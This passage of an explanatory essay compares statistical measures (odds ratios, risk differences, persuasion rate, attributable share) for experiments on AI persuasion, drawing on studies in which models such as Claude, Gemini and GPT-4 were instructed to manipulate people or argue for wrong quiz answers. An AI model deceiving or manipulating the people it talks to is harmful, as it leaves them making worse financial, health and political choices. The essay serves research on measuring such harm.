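The table shows how much each group changed political opinions, relative to an unrelated chat, and how much more the AI changed them than that group did. Both are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
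| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved opinion by about 13 points more than an unrelated chat did, and by 4 to 8 points more than humans did, depending on whom the researchers recruited. Anyone claiming that an AI is "more persuasive than humans" therefore needs to describe the humans. Readers could easily mistake a lead over untrained volunteers for superhuman ability, so the results against the debaters are more impressive.

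Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the comparison largely removes any effect of the AI or human label. The conversations still differed in length and speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6). The AI's lead in the table seems to come mostly from how much it can write in the time available, not from choosing better words.

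Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on society depends on what AI persuasion replaces. The relevant effect is about 6 points per conversation if AI persuasion replaces canvassers one for one, and about 13 points if it reaches people who would otherwise have heard from nobody.

### What "more than 3x" means

The fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional canvasser, or to an AI about an unrelated topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. In their abstract, Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as "more than 3x more effective" than the canvassers, but they don't specify which quantity they compared. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* (2026), an interview with Hackenburg, repeats the figure as "roughly three times more effective" and doesn't specify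 the quantity either.

The share of people who donated was at most about 1.4 times as high with the AI as with canvassers, so it can't have been three times as high. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3p over the control group. Because nobody could give more than £1, at least 21% of the AI group must have donated. That share was 6.0 percentage points higher than in the canvassers' group, so at least 15% of the canvassers' group must have donated too.

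It also probably doesn't mean that people gave three times as much money in total. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p over the control group. For the AI group's average to be three times the canvassers' average, the control group would have had to give less than a penny each. People are usually more generous than that with experimental bonuses. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants without advice gave away nearly a third of their possible prize. If the control group here gave 30p on average, the AI group gave about 51p and the canvassers' group about 37p, again a ratio of 1.4.

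The appropriate measure is the ratio of the uplifts in the average amount given, 21.3p ÷ 6.6p = 3.2. Over 1,000 conversations, the AI would raise £213 more than unrelated chats would, and canvassers would raise £66 more.

Whether a charity should expect three times the income depends on what people would donate without either persuader. The control group had no fundraising conversation, but the researchers still offered it a bonus and an easy way to donate. When no canvasser comes to the door, people usually aren't asked for money and don't donate. The charity would then credit a canvasser with the full 37p in the example above and the AI with the full 51p, which is about 40% more.

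The ratio is also imprecise, because the canvassers' uplift could be from 1.5p to 11.6p. The published intervals imply a 95% interval for the ratio from about 2 to more than 11. The difference between the AI and the canvassers is 14.7p and is estimated much more precisely, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. It also doesn't depend on how much the control group gave, so it would have been a better headline figure.

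### The case for three arms

An experiment on manipulation should have at least three arms: people who decide unaided, people who use an honest or neutral AI, and people who use a manipulative one. The quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* came close to this design. Quiz takers gave wrong answers 27.3 percentage points more often when Claude argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. Without a group that answered alone, that whole gap would have seemed to be the effect of deception. Comparison with that group shows that 15.1 points came from deceptive arguments making people less accurate than they were alone, and the other 12.2 came from truthful arguments making them more accurate.

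The harm done is the relevant figure for a court deciding whether a company's chatbot left a customer worse off than if they had never used it. A regulator deciding whether to let a company replace an honest assistant with a manipulative one should also count the help users would lose. The regulator's comparison is becoming more realistic as people get used to consulting AI. Hackenburg told Falling Walls that 900 million people talk to a chatbot every week. For many of them, the alternative to a manipulative assistant may be a better assistant rather than deciding alone.

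The arms need to be otherwise alike. The honest and manipulative agents should use the same model, see the same information and talk for about as long. If the AI groups rate their options twice, the unaided group should do so too, after a similar interval and with as much time to think. Otherwise some of the apparent harm or help will come from people reconsidering their ratings, which they might have done without the AI.

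The main objection to adding an arm without AI is the cost of recruiting more participants. Splitting a fixed number of participants three ways instead of two makes the confidence interval for each comparison about 22% wider, and restoring the original precision takes 50% more people. The third arm is a poor use of money for a laboratory that only wants to rank two models. But it is hard to avoid when the goal is to measure how much harm manipulation does, because adding participants to the two AI arms cannot show what people would have done without either AI.

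## Risk differences, risk ratios and odds ratios

An experiment with a yes-or-no outcome and one comparison condition produces four counts, which are the numbers of people in each group who did and did not make the target choice. Risk differences, risk ratios and odds ratios combine these counts in different ways. The Google DeepMind experiments are a useful example because Akbulut and colleagues reported their results as odds ratios but also published the counts.

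In one task, people divided an imaginary sum of money between a stable fund and a riskier one. The table covers people who at first put most of the money in one fund and were then shown the case for the other. Some got it from Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and others read it on cards. People "switched" if they ended up with most of the money in the other fund.

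| | Switched | Did not switch | Total | Share who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the AI | 327 | 175 | 502 | 65.1% |
| Read the cards | 153 | 282 | 435 | 35.2% |

If p₁ is the target-choice rate with the AI and p₀ is the rate in the comparison condition, the three measures are

risk difference = p₁ − p₀ = 30 percentage points

risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀ = 1.85

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] = 3.44

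With the AI, 327 people switched and 175 didn't, so the odds of switching were 327 ÷ 175 = 1.869. With the cards, the odds were 0.543. The odds ratio is 1.869 ÷ 0.543 = 3.44.

All three figures are correct. Per 100 people, the AI led 30 more people to switch than the cards did, or 1.85 times as many (the risk ratio). The odds ratio is almost twice the risk ratio, although both are calculated from the same 937 people.

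### How the experiments worked

Akbulut and colleagues recruited 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India through crowd-working platforms. In each domain (public policy, finance and health), the researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to read cards and a third to each of two versions of the AI. Both versions had a covert goal. The researchers instructed one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt ("explicit steering"), and the other not to deceive ("non-explicit steering").

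Participants gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after either exchanging at least five rounds of messages with the AI or turning over a set of cards. The policy task covered one of three national policies, and its six cards all argued for the same side. In the finance task, three cards praised one fund and three criticised the other, in the style of analysts' comments. The health task offered two fictitious supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger but riskier. Its cards looked like reviews from a focus group.

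The researchers measured a change of belief differently depending on a person's first rating. People who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. People who started on the same side, or at exactly 50, "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Everyone gave the first rating before the persuasion began, so random assignment still makes the AI and card groups comparable within each of these two sets.

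Participants then had two chances to act. In the policy task, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. The petition always matched the participant's final opinion, so only people who ended up on the AI's side could sign a petition supporting that side. In the finance task, they could ask to see an adviser or stake an extra bonus on their investment strategy. In the health task, they could ask to see an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial of their chosen supplement. The organisations and products were invented, as participants learned afterwards.

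The finance and health actions don't quite measure target choices. Akbulut and colleagues count someone who rejected the AI's fund and staked the bonus on the other one the same as someone the AI persuaded. A rise in staking could therefore mean talking to the AI made people more confident in whatever they had chosen.

### One-sided cards as the baseline

Because the cards were persuasive too, some of the 35.2% who switched after reading them probably would not have switched without them. If 20% would have switched without any persuasion, the AI's uplift over no persuasion would be 45 percentage points and its odds ratio about 7.5, compared with 30 points and 3.44 when measured against the cards.

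The rates in the card group also varied widely between domains. The table shows results for the AI with instructions to manipulate.

| Outcome | Domain | Cards | AI | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Finance | 17% | 49% | 32 points | 4.76 |
| | Public policy | 47% | 56% | 9 points | 1.46 |
| | Health | 58% | 59% | 1 point | 1.04 |
| Flipped belief | Finance | 35% | 65% | 30 points | 3.44 |
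| | Public policy | 31% | 49% | 18 points | 2.10 |
| | Health | 46% | 55% | 9 points | 1.42 |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. But a larger share of people strengthened their belief after talking to the AI in the health task (59%) than in the finance task (49%). Finance has the higher odds ratio because so few people strengthened their belief after reading the finance cards.

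Akbulut and colleagues caution that the health cards were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain the low odds ratios in that domain. They suggest that people may find focus-group reviews more appealing than analysts' opinions or summaries of search results.

As a rough estimate from the counts, if only 35% of people had flipped after reading the health cards, as in finance, the health odds ratio for flipping would have been 2.26 instead of 1.42, and the uplift would have been 20 points instead of 9. That would have closed about half of the gap with finance. The AI may also have been less persuasive in health. Participants rated how knowledgeable it was at 3.3 out of 5 in health and 4.2 in finance, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training on health topics made it less engaging.

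Another possible explanation for the finance results is that people rarely strengthen a view about funds, whatever they read. In that case, the AI's 49% is impressive and the cards were not especially weak. A group that received no persuasion would help to show which explanation is right.

### Equal odds ratios, unequal uplifts

Two of the public-policy results have an odds ratio of 1.25. One is for signing the petition after talking to the AI that had no instructions to manipulate, and the other is for donating after talking to the AI that was instructed to manipulate.

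| Action | Cards | AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 5.2 points | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| Donating | 12.1% | 14.7% | 2.6 points | 1.22 | 1.25 |

Among 1,000 people, the AI would add 52 signatures and 26 donors compared with the cards. The uplift is twice as large for the petition, while the risk ratio is larger for donations. The odds ratios are equal, so a reader who saw only those would not see either difference.

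The 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1 to 9 points for the petition and from just below zero to about 5 points for donations, so the true uplifts could be equal. The underlying problem would remain even with more data, because a given odds ratio corresponds to a larger uplift when the rates are near 50% than when they are near 0% or 100%.

This makes it hard to interpret an odds ratio published without its rates. Google DeepMind's model card for a later model, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), gives a "maximum odds ratio of 3.6x" for harmful manipulation relative to a non-AI baseline. The next table shows what an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean at different baselines.

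| Rate in the comparison condition | Rate with the AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 2.5 points | 3.5 |
| 20% | 47.4% | 27.4 points | 2.4 |
| 50% | 78.3% | 28.3 points | 1.6 |
| 80% | 93.5% | 13.5 points | 1.2 |
| 95% | 98.6% | 3.6 points | 1.04 |

Google DeepMind uses these measurements in decisions about releasing models. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), researchers ran a study with 610 people in Britain and calculated odds ratios relative to flashcards. They concluded that the results did not come near the company's alert thresholds for manipulation. The company defines the dangerous level of capability partly by the additional harm it would cause. That harm depends on how many more people make a harmful choice, and researchers can't calculate that number from an odds ratio without a baseline rate.

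### Misreading odds ratios as "times as likely"

The AI made switching 1.85 times as likely, which corresponds here to an odds ratio of 3.44. People often misread that odds ratio as meaning that switching was 3.44 times as likely, and the "x" in "3.6x" makes this mistake even easier.

A little algebra shows where the gap comes from:

odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₁)

In the finance example, 64.8% of people did not switch after reading the cards and 34.9% did not switch after talking to the AI. The ratio of these percentages is 1.86, and multiplying it by the risk ratio of 1.85 gives the odds ratio of 3.44. When switching is rare in both groups, almost everyone is a non-switcher, so the ratio of non-switchers is close to 1 and the odds ratio nearly equals the risk ratio. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of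 Odds Ratios*, suggest that the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio well when the outcome occurs in less than about 10% of people. Target choices in persuasion experiments are usually much more common than that.

Unless the effect is zero, the odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio, so reading it as a risk ratio exaggerates the effect. Knol and colleagues describe an American study of referrals for a heart procedure. The odds ratio for referral was 0.6 for black patients compared with white patients, and for women compared with men. A newspaper reported that black people and women were 40% less likely to be referred. The risk ratio was 0.93, so they were 7% less likely.

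Researchers make this mistake too. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites a review of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology that found 26% misinterpreted odds ratios as risk ratios.

Readers who know the comparison rate can convert an odds ratio themselves:

risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)

With p₀ = 0.352 and an odds ratio of 3.44, this gives 1.85 again. The conversion is exact for odds ratios calculated directly from counts, like those of Akbulut and colleagues. Knol and colleagues warn that the conversion tends to exaggerate the risk ratio when the odds ratio comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other characteristics.

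### When every subgroup has a different odds ratio from the whole

Suppose half the participants in an experiment trust chatbots and half are sceptical. The numbers below come from an example by Greenland and colleagues that *Regression and Causality* (2020) reproduces, but the setting here is persuasion.

| Participants | Cards | AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
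| Trusting half | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Sceptical half | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Everyone | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.50 | 2.25 |

The odds ratio is 2.67 among both trusting people and sceptics, but 2.25 for everyone together. Both odds ratios are correct, and statisticians call the discrepancy non-collapsibility. It isn't confounding, which would require the AI group and the card group to have different mixes of people, because both are exactly half trusting and half sceptical.

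This happens because odds don't average the way percentages do. If everyone had the same 40% chance of choosing the target after reading the cards, an odds ratio of 2.67 would raise that chance to 64%. But the 40% in the table is an average of people at 60% and people at 20%, and the same odds ratio raises each of those rates by only 20 points. So the overall rate rises to 60%, which gives a smaller odds ratio.

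The risk difference does not have this problem. The overall risk ratio is 1.50, which at least lies between the two subgroup values. In *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016) give weights that always combine subgroup risk differences or risk ratios into the overall figure. They also prove that no such general weights exist for odds ratios.

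The overall odds ratio can differ greatly from the odds ratios within subgroups. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) gives an example in which the odds ratio is 9 in each of two subgroups and 5.4 overall. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), a large gap requires both a strong effect and subgroups with very different baselines. For odds ratios near 1.25, the gap is usually minor.

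This matters for persuasion research because researchers often adjust for people's initial opinions, which strongly predict their final ones, to make estimates more precise. In the example, a study that adjusted for trust would report an odds ratio of 2.67, and a study that didn't would report 2.25. Someone comparing the two might conclude that one AI was more persuasive, even if the studies had used the same AI and found the same uplift.

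### Odds ratios for attitude scales

Many persuasion studies ask how strongly people agree with a statement, which gives an ordered scale instead of a yes-or-no choice. An early and much-quoted example is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for ten minutes against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side. Some opponents received personal information about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

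Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Salvi and colleagues reversed the scores where necessary so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. They found that the odds of higher agreement were 81.2% greater after debating GPT-4 with personal information than after debating a person without it, an odds ratio of 1.81 (95% interval 1.26 to 2.61).

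An odds ratio needs two categories, and a five-point scale can be cut into two in four places: above 1, 2, 3 or 4. Salvi and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes the AI multiplies the odds by the same number at every cut. Its advantage over averaging the scores is that it doesn't treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4.

The middle column below shows invented final scores after debating a person. Applying an odds ratio of 1.81 to these scores gives the right-hand column.

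| Final agreement with the opponent | After debating a person | After debating GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 80% | 88% |
| Above 2 | 55% | 69% |
| Above 3 (agrees) | 35% | 49% |
| Above 4 (strongly agrees) | 10% | 17% |

The share of people who agree with their opponent rises by 14 percentage points, or about 40% of its original value. The average score rises by 0.43 points. Of the measures in the table, only the odds rise by 81%. Salvi and colleagues also ran an ordinary linear regression on their real data and found an average difference of 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

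More than half of that 0.36-point difference came from people moving away from human opponents, rather than towards GPT-4. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, reported that people who debated a person moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent, while those who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal information moved 0.14 points towards it. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves by arguing for their assigned side first.

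The published paper also reports that, among debates in which the AI and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive "64.4% of the time". This is the odds ratio expressed as a probability, 1.81 ÷ 2.81. Two equally persuasive opponents would each score 50%. For a yes-or-no outcome, the figure is exact. If one person is chosen at random from each group and their outcomes differ, the person from the AI group made the target choice 64.4% of the time. For a scale with more categories, it is only approximate, and in the invented example above it would be about 62%.

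Other accounts soon misstated what both numbers meant. A University of Groningen teaching page, using the earlier version's figure, said participants were "81.7% more likely" to increase their agreement. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, a notice for journalists, and Gizmodo both reported that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive" than humans.

Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) retracted that claim because of a calculation error. The corrected increase in the odds is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The finding that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than human debaters still holds.

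### The case for odds ratios

One advantage of odds ratios is that they never imply an impossible rate. The finance experiment's risk ratio of 1.85 couldn't apply to people who already had a 60% chance of choosing the target, because their chance with the AI would be 111%. Its risk difference of 30 points couldn't apply to people at 80%, who would end up at 110%. Its odds ratio of 3.44 would raise these two groups to 84% and 93%. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) cites this as a reason why a single odds ratio could hold across studies with very different baselines, but it doesn't show that one does.

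Odds ratios also show the same size of effect whichever outcome researchers count. In the policy experiments, people who talked to the AI with instructions to manipulate were 22% more likely to donate than people who read the cards, but only 3% less likely to keep their money. These two risk ratios describe the same decisions, yet the first makes the effect look much larger. The odds ratio is 1.25 for donating and 0.80 for not donating, and each is 1 divided by the other. The risk difference is also consistent, changing only in sign, from +2.6 to −2.6 points.

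Researchers can also estimate odds ratios from studies that select people by outcome. An investigator might compare the chat histories of 200 people who fell for a scam with those of 200 who didn't. Because the investigator chose to recruit equal numbers of victims and non-victims, the data can't be used to estimate what share of chatbot users become victims, or to calculate a risk ratio directly. The odds ratio doesn't depend on the proportion of victims recruited. But the investigator didn't randomly assign people to use the chatbot, so the odds ratio might not measure the chatbot's effect.

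The most common reason for reporting odds ratios is practical. Logistic regression, the standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes, produces them automatically. In a simple version,

log odds of the target choice = a + b × AI + c × initial opinion

where "AI" is 1 for people who talked to the AI and 0 for everyone else. The number b is the logarithm of the odds ratio. The model keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1, and accounting for initial opinion usually makes it easier to detect an effect.

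But researchers who use logistic regression don't have to report its odds ratio as their main result. They can use the fitted model to predict each participant's chance of making the target choice twice, once with "AI" set to 1 and once with it set to 0, leaving the participant's initial opinion unchanged. The average difference between the two predictions is an estimate of the uplift:

average risk difference = average of (predicted chance with the AI − predicted chance without it)

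In the example of trusting and sceptical participants, the model's odds ratio would be 2.67. Its predictions would be 80% with the AI and 60% without for a trusting person, and 40% and 20% for a sceptic. Averaged over everyone, the predictions are 60% with the AI and 40% without, an uplift of 20 points. The same averages give an odds ratio of 2.25, which is the figure an unadjusted study would report.

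Researchers can estimate risk ratios directly with other models, such as Poisson regression with suitable standard errors. Knol and colleagues found that medical researchers rarely did so. Of 193 trials with yes-or-no primary outcomes, 15 adjusted their results with logistic regression, and only 4 used a method that estimated risk ratios directly. Averaging the logistic model's predictions takes a few more lines of code but no new model.

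## The persuasion rate

An AI can't persuade someone to buy a bad investment if that person would have bought it anyway. The persuasion rate therefore excludes such people and measures the share of everyone else whom the AI moved to the target choice.

In the investment example, where the AI raised the number of buyers in 100 from 30 to 45, it had 70 non-buyers to persuade. If it persuaded 15 of them and deterred none of the other 30 from buying, the persuasion rate is 15 ÷ 70, or about 21%.

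### From the definition to the formula

Jun and Lee define the persuasion rate as a conditional probability:

persuasion rate = P(Y(1) = 1 given Y(0) = 0)

This is the chance that a person makes the target choice with the AI, given that they would not have made it without the AI. The four response types show which assumption an experiment needs to estimate it. Let E be the share of people who choose the target either way, N the share who never choose it, T the share the AI moves towards it and A the share the AI moves away. Then

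p₁ = E + T

p₀ = E + A

1 − p₀ = N + T

persuasion rate = T ÷ (N + T)

The two rates give the denominator, 1 − p₀, but not T on its own. Subtracting the second line from the first gives p₁ − p₀ = T − A. Under monotonicity of choices, the AI moves nobody away from the target, so A is zero and T equals the uplift. Therefore

persuasion rate = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀)

Rearranged, the formula splits the uplift into two parts:

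uplift = persuasion rate × share who would not otherwise have made the target choice

An uplift of 6 points could mean that, out of every 100 people, the AI persuaded 6 of the 10 who were not already going to choose the target (60%), or 6 of 60 such people (10%). The AI changes the same number of choices in both cases, but it is a far more effective persuader in the first.

*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2026) makes the same point about a reform of political education in Chinese high schools. The reform might have changed few opinions because most students already agreed with the lessons, or because the lessons persuaded only a small share of those who didn't. In the first case the government could target the lessons better, and in the second it might need different lessons.

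### Fox News, insecticides and smoking

DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) introduced the persuasion rate to economics in *The Fox News Effect*. Between 1996 and 2000, the conservative channel Fox News reached cable systems in some American towns but not others. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared voting in 9,256 towns and found that the channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

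That figure is small partly because most people in those towns didn't watch Fox News, and many who did were already Republicans. Allowing for both, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. For that estimate, they counted anyone who recalled watching in the past week as a viewer. When they counted only people whose viewing diaries showed at least one full half-hour, the estimate rose to between 11% and 28%, because the same change in votes was divided among fewer viewers.

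The persuasion rate also depends on which non-Republicans are in the denominator. *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a later chapter on the same channel, separates the share of Democratic voters who switched sides from the share of non-voters who turned out to vote. Jun and Lee reanalysed an experiment that gave people free subscriptions to *The Washington Post* before a governor's election. They estimated that reading a newspaper persuaded at least 7% of the people who would not otherwise have voted Democratic. When they left out people who would not have voted at all, the minimum rose to 10%.

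In *Mindel C. Sheps*, Huitfeldt (2022) traces the persuasion rate formula to *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide* (1925), in which the entomologist W. S. Abbott accounted for insects that would have died without the spray. If 80 out of 100 unsprayed insects survive and 40 out of 100 sprayed ones do, the spray killed half of those that would have lived.

Sheps, a Canadian physician and statistician, proposed the same calculation for medicine in 1958, using smoking as one of her examples. If smoking saves nobody's life, dividing the fall in survival by the survival rate among non-smokers gives the share of people killed by smoking among those who would otherwise have lived. The percentage rise in deaths can't be interpreted as a share of a group in this way. Similarly, purchases in the investment example rise by 50%, from 30 to 45, but the AI didn't persuade 50% of any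 identifiable group.

Huitfeldt also counts the psychologist Patricia Cheng's theory of causal power among the rediscoveries. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "probability of sufficiency" is closely related, but it covers only people who did not receive the treatment. Jun and Lee point out that this restriction matters in observational studies. For example, Fox News might persuade its viewers more easily than it would persuade people who avoid it. In a randomised experiment, the treated and untreated groups are alike on average, so the probability of sufficiency equals the persuasion rate.

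Huitfeldt favors Sheps's measure mainly because it may stay the same when baselines differ. Suppose one person in five does whatever a chatbot recommends, and these people are as likely as anyone else to choose the target without it. The persuasion rate is 20% at every baseline, while the uplift is 18 points where the baseline is 10% and 6 points where it is 70%. A fixed persuasion rate also never implies that more than 100% of people choose the target, whereas a fixed risk difference or risk ratio can.

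Whether persuasion works this way is an open question. Huitfeldt suggests an evolutionary reason why reactions to drugs would follow this pattern, since traits that affect the response to modern medicines made no difference to ancestors who never took any. But people have always had to deal with persuaders, so that reasoning doesn't carry over to persuasion.

### The attributable share

The persuasion rate starts with people who would not have made the target choice and gives the share the AI moved. The attributable share starts with people who made the target choice under the AI and gives the share who would not have made it otherwise:

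attributable share = P(Y(0) = 0 given Y(1) = 1) = T ÷ (E + T)

Under monotonicity, this becomes

attributable share = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ = 1 − 1 ÷ risk ratio

In the investment example, the attributable share is 15 ÷ 45 = 33%. A developer who wants to know how easily its model persuades people would use the persuasion rate, which is 21%. An ombudsman with 45 complaints from buyers would use the attributable share to estimate that 15 of them would have kept their money without the AI.

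Jun and Lee call the two figures the forward and backward persuasion rates. The backward rate equals Pearl's "probability of necessity", which they describe as useful for assessing causation in law. Civil courts often require a claimant to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Under monotonicity, the attributable share passes 50% when the AI more than doubles the target-choice rate. But that share is an average over all the buyers, and a particular buyer's emails or chat history might be strong evidence that the AI did not change that buyer's choice.

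### The quiz under five measures

In Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment, Claude argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The results show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Measure | Claude arguing for the wrong answer | Claude arguing for the right answer | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-choice rate, alone → with Claude | 29.8% → 44.9% | 70.2% → 82.4% | |
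| Risk difference | 15.1 points | 12.2 points | Deception |
| Risk ratio | 1.51 | 1.17 | Deception |
| Odds ratio | 1.92 | 1.99 | About equal |
| Persuasion rate | 21.5% | 40.9% | Honesty |
| Attributable share | 33.6% | 14.8% | Deception |

Deception looks stronger than honesty, equal to it or weaker, depending on the row. The calculations are all correct, but they answer different questions.

The risk difference is the net number of answers that changed per 100 questions, so it suits someone worried about total damage. But the gap of 2.9 points could easily be due to chance, because the published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of very roughly −4 to +9 points.

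The persuasion rate is the share of answers Claude changed out of those it had a chance to change. When it argued for the right answer, about 30 answers in 100 would otherwise have been wrong, and it corrected 12 of them, a rate of about 40%. When it argued for the wrong answer, about 70 in 100 would otherwise have been right, and it made 15 of them wrong, a rate of about 21%. Honest persuasion therefore succeeded nearly twice as often as deception. The 95% intervals are about 31% to 49% for honesty and 16% to 27% for deception, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

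The attributable share is the fraction of people's wrong (or right) answers that Claude caused. Deceptive Claude caused a third of the wrong answers people gave after talking to it, but honest Claude caused only about a seventh of the right ones, because most people would have got those right anyway.

Odds ratios are appropriate if people answer by weighing the evidence for two options and Claude's arguments add a fixed amount to one side. On that view, Claude pushed about equally hard in both directions, though this may be a coincidence. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy was 75.3% without DeepSeek, 83.6% when it argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. The odds ratio was higher for deception (about 2.2, compared with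 1.7 for honesty), but the persuasion rate was still higher for honesty (34%, compared with 23% for deception).

The persuasion rate leaves out people who already agree with the persuader, but it includes people who would never change their minds. Many of the 70 right answers probably came from people who knew the answer, whereas the 30 wrong ones may have included many guesses. A lower persuasion rate for lies would therefore not show that lies are inherently less convincing than the truth.

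As an extreme case, suppose that every error people made alone was an unlucky guess between two options. About as many guesses would then have been lucky, so 40 of the 70 right answers would have come from knowledge and 30 from luck. If Claude could change only guesses, it reversed 15 of the 30 lucky ones (51%) when deceptive and 12 of the 30 unlucky ones (41%) when honest, which would again make deception the stronger of the two. Claude probably also talked some people out of things they knew, so the truth is likely to lie somewhere in between.

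None of this affects the comparison between Claude and the human persuaders, because both faced the same baseline for each target. All five measures rise with the target-choice rate, so Claude scores higher than the humans on all five. Its persuasion rate for wrong answers was 21.5%, compared with 11.1% for humans.

### An interval for the finance results

The finance experiment by Akbulut and colleagues contains a similar reversal. These are the results for the AI instructed to manipulate, compared with one-sided cards.

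| Measure | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief |
|---|---|---|
| Rate after cards → rate after AI | 16.8% → 49.1% | 35.2% → 65.1% |
| Risk difference | 32 points | 30 points |
| Odds ratio | 4.76 | 3.44 |
| Persuasion rate | 39% | 46% |
| Attributable share | 66% | 46% |

By odds ratio, the AI was better at strengthening people's existing preferences than at reversing them, but by persuasion rate it was better at reversing them. So few people strengthened their preference after reading the cards that even though the AI multiplied the odds nearly fivefold, half of its group still didn't strengthen theirs. More people reversed their preference after reading the cards, which left fewer for the AI to persuade, but it persuaded almost half of those.

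Before explaining a reversal like this, it is worth checking that the difference is real. A confidence interval for the persuasion rate is easiest to calculate from the share of people who resisted:

1 − persuasion rate = (1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)

This is a risk ratio for not making the target choice, so the usual method for risk ratios works. If n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the two groups, the logarithm of this ratio has a variance of approximately

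p₁ ÷ [(1 − p₁)n₁] + p₀ ÷ [(1 − p₀)n₀]

After talking to the AI, 327 of 502 people flipped their beliefs, compared with 153 of 435 after reading the cards. The ratio of the shares who did not flip is 0.349 ÷ 0.648 = 0.538, and its logarithm is −0.620. The logarithm has a variance of 0.0037 + 0.0012 = 0.0050, so its standard error is 0.070. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.759 to −0.482, and exponentiating gives 0.468 to 0.617. Subtracting these from 1 gives a 95% interval of 38% to 53% for the persuasion rate.

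For strengthened beliefs, the counts are 316 of 644 and 99 of 588, and the interval is 33% to 44%. The two intervals overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. Each participant counted towards only one of the two outcomes, so a simple test can compare the persuasion rates directly. If the rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. The gap between the odds ratios is about as uncertain, so the data don't firmly support either ranking.

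The two outcomes also differ in difficulty. Someone who put 55% of the money in one fund could flip by moving a little over 5% of the total to the other. To count as strengthening their preference, the same person had to raise the 55% to at least 77.5%. Even a precisely measured difference between the persuasion rates might therefore reflect these thresholds rather than how open people were to the AI.

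### When the AI also puts people off

All these calculations assume that the AI moves nobody away from the target choice. But Jun and Lee warn that an overly manipulative message may cause resistance instead of persuasion. The table shows the two invented populations of 100 people introduced with the four response types, and a third. In all three, 30 people choose the target without the AI and 45 choose it with the AI.

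| | Nobody put off | A few put off | As many as possible put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the target either way | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Never choose it | 55 | 50 | 25 |
| Moved towards it | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| Moved away from it | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| True persuasion rate | 21% | 29% | 64% |
| True attributable share | 33% | 44% | 100% |

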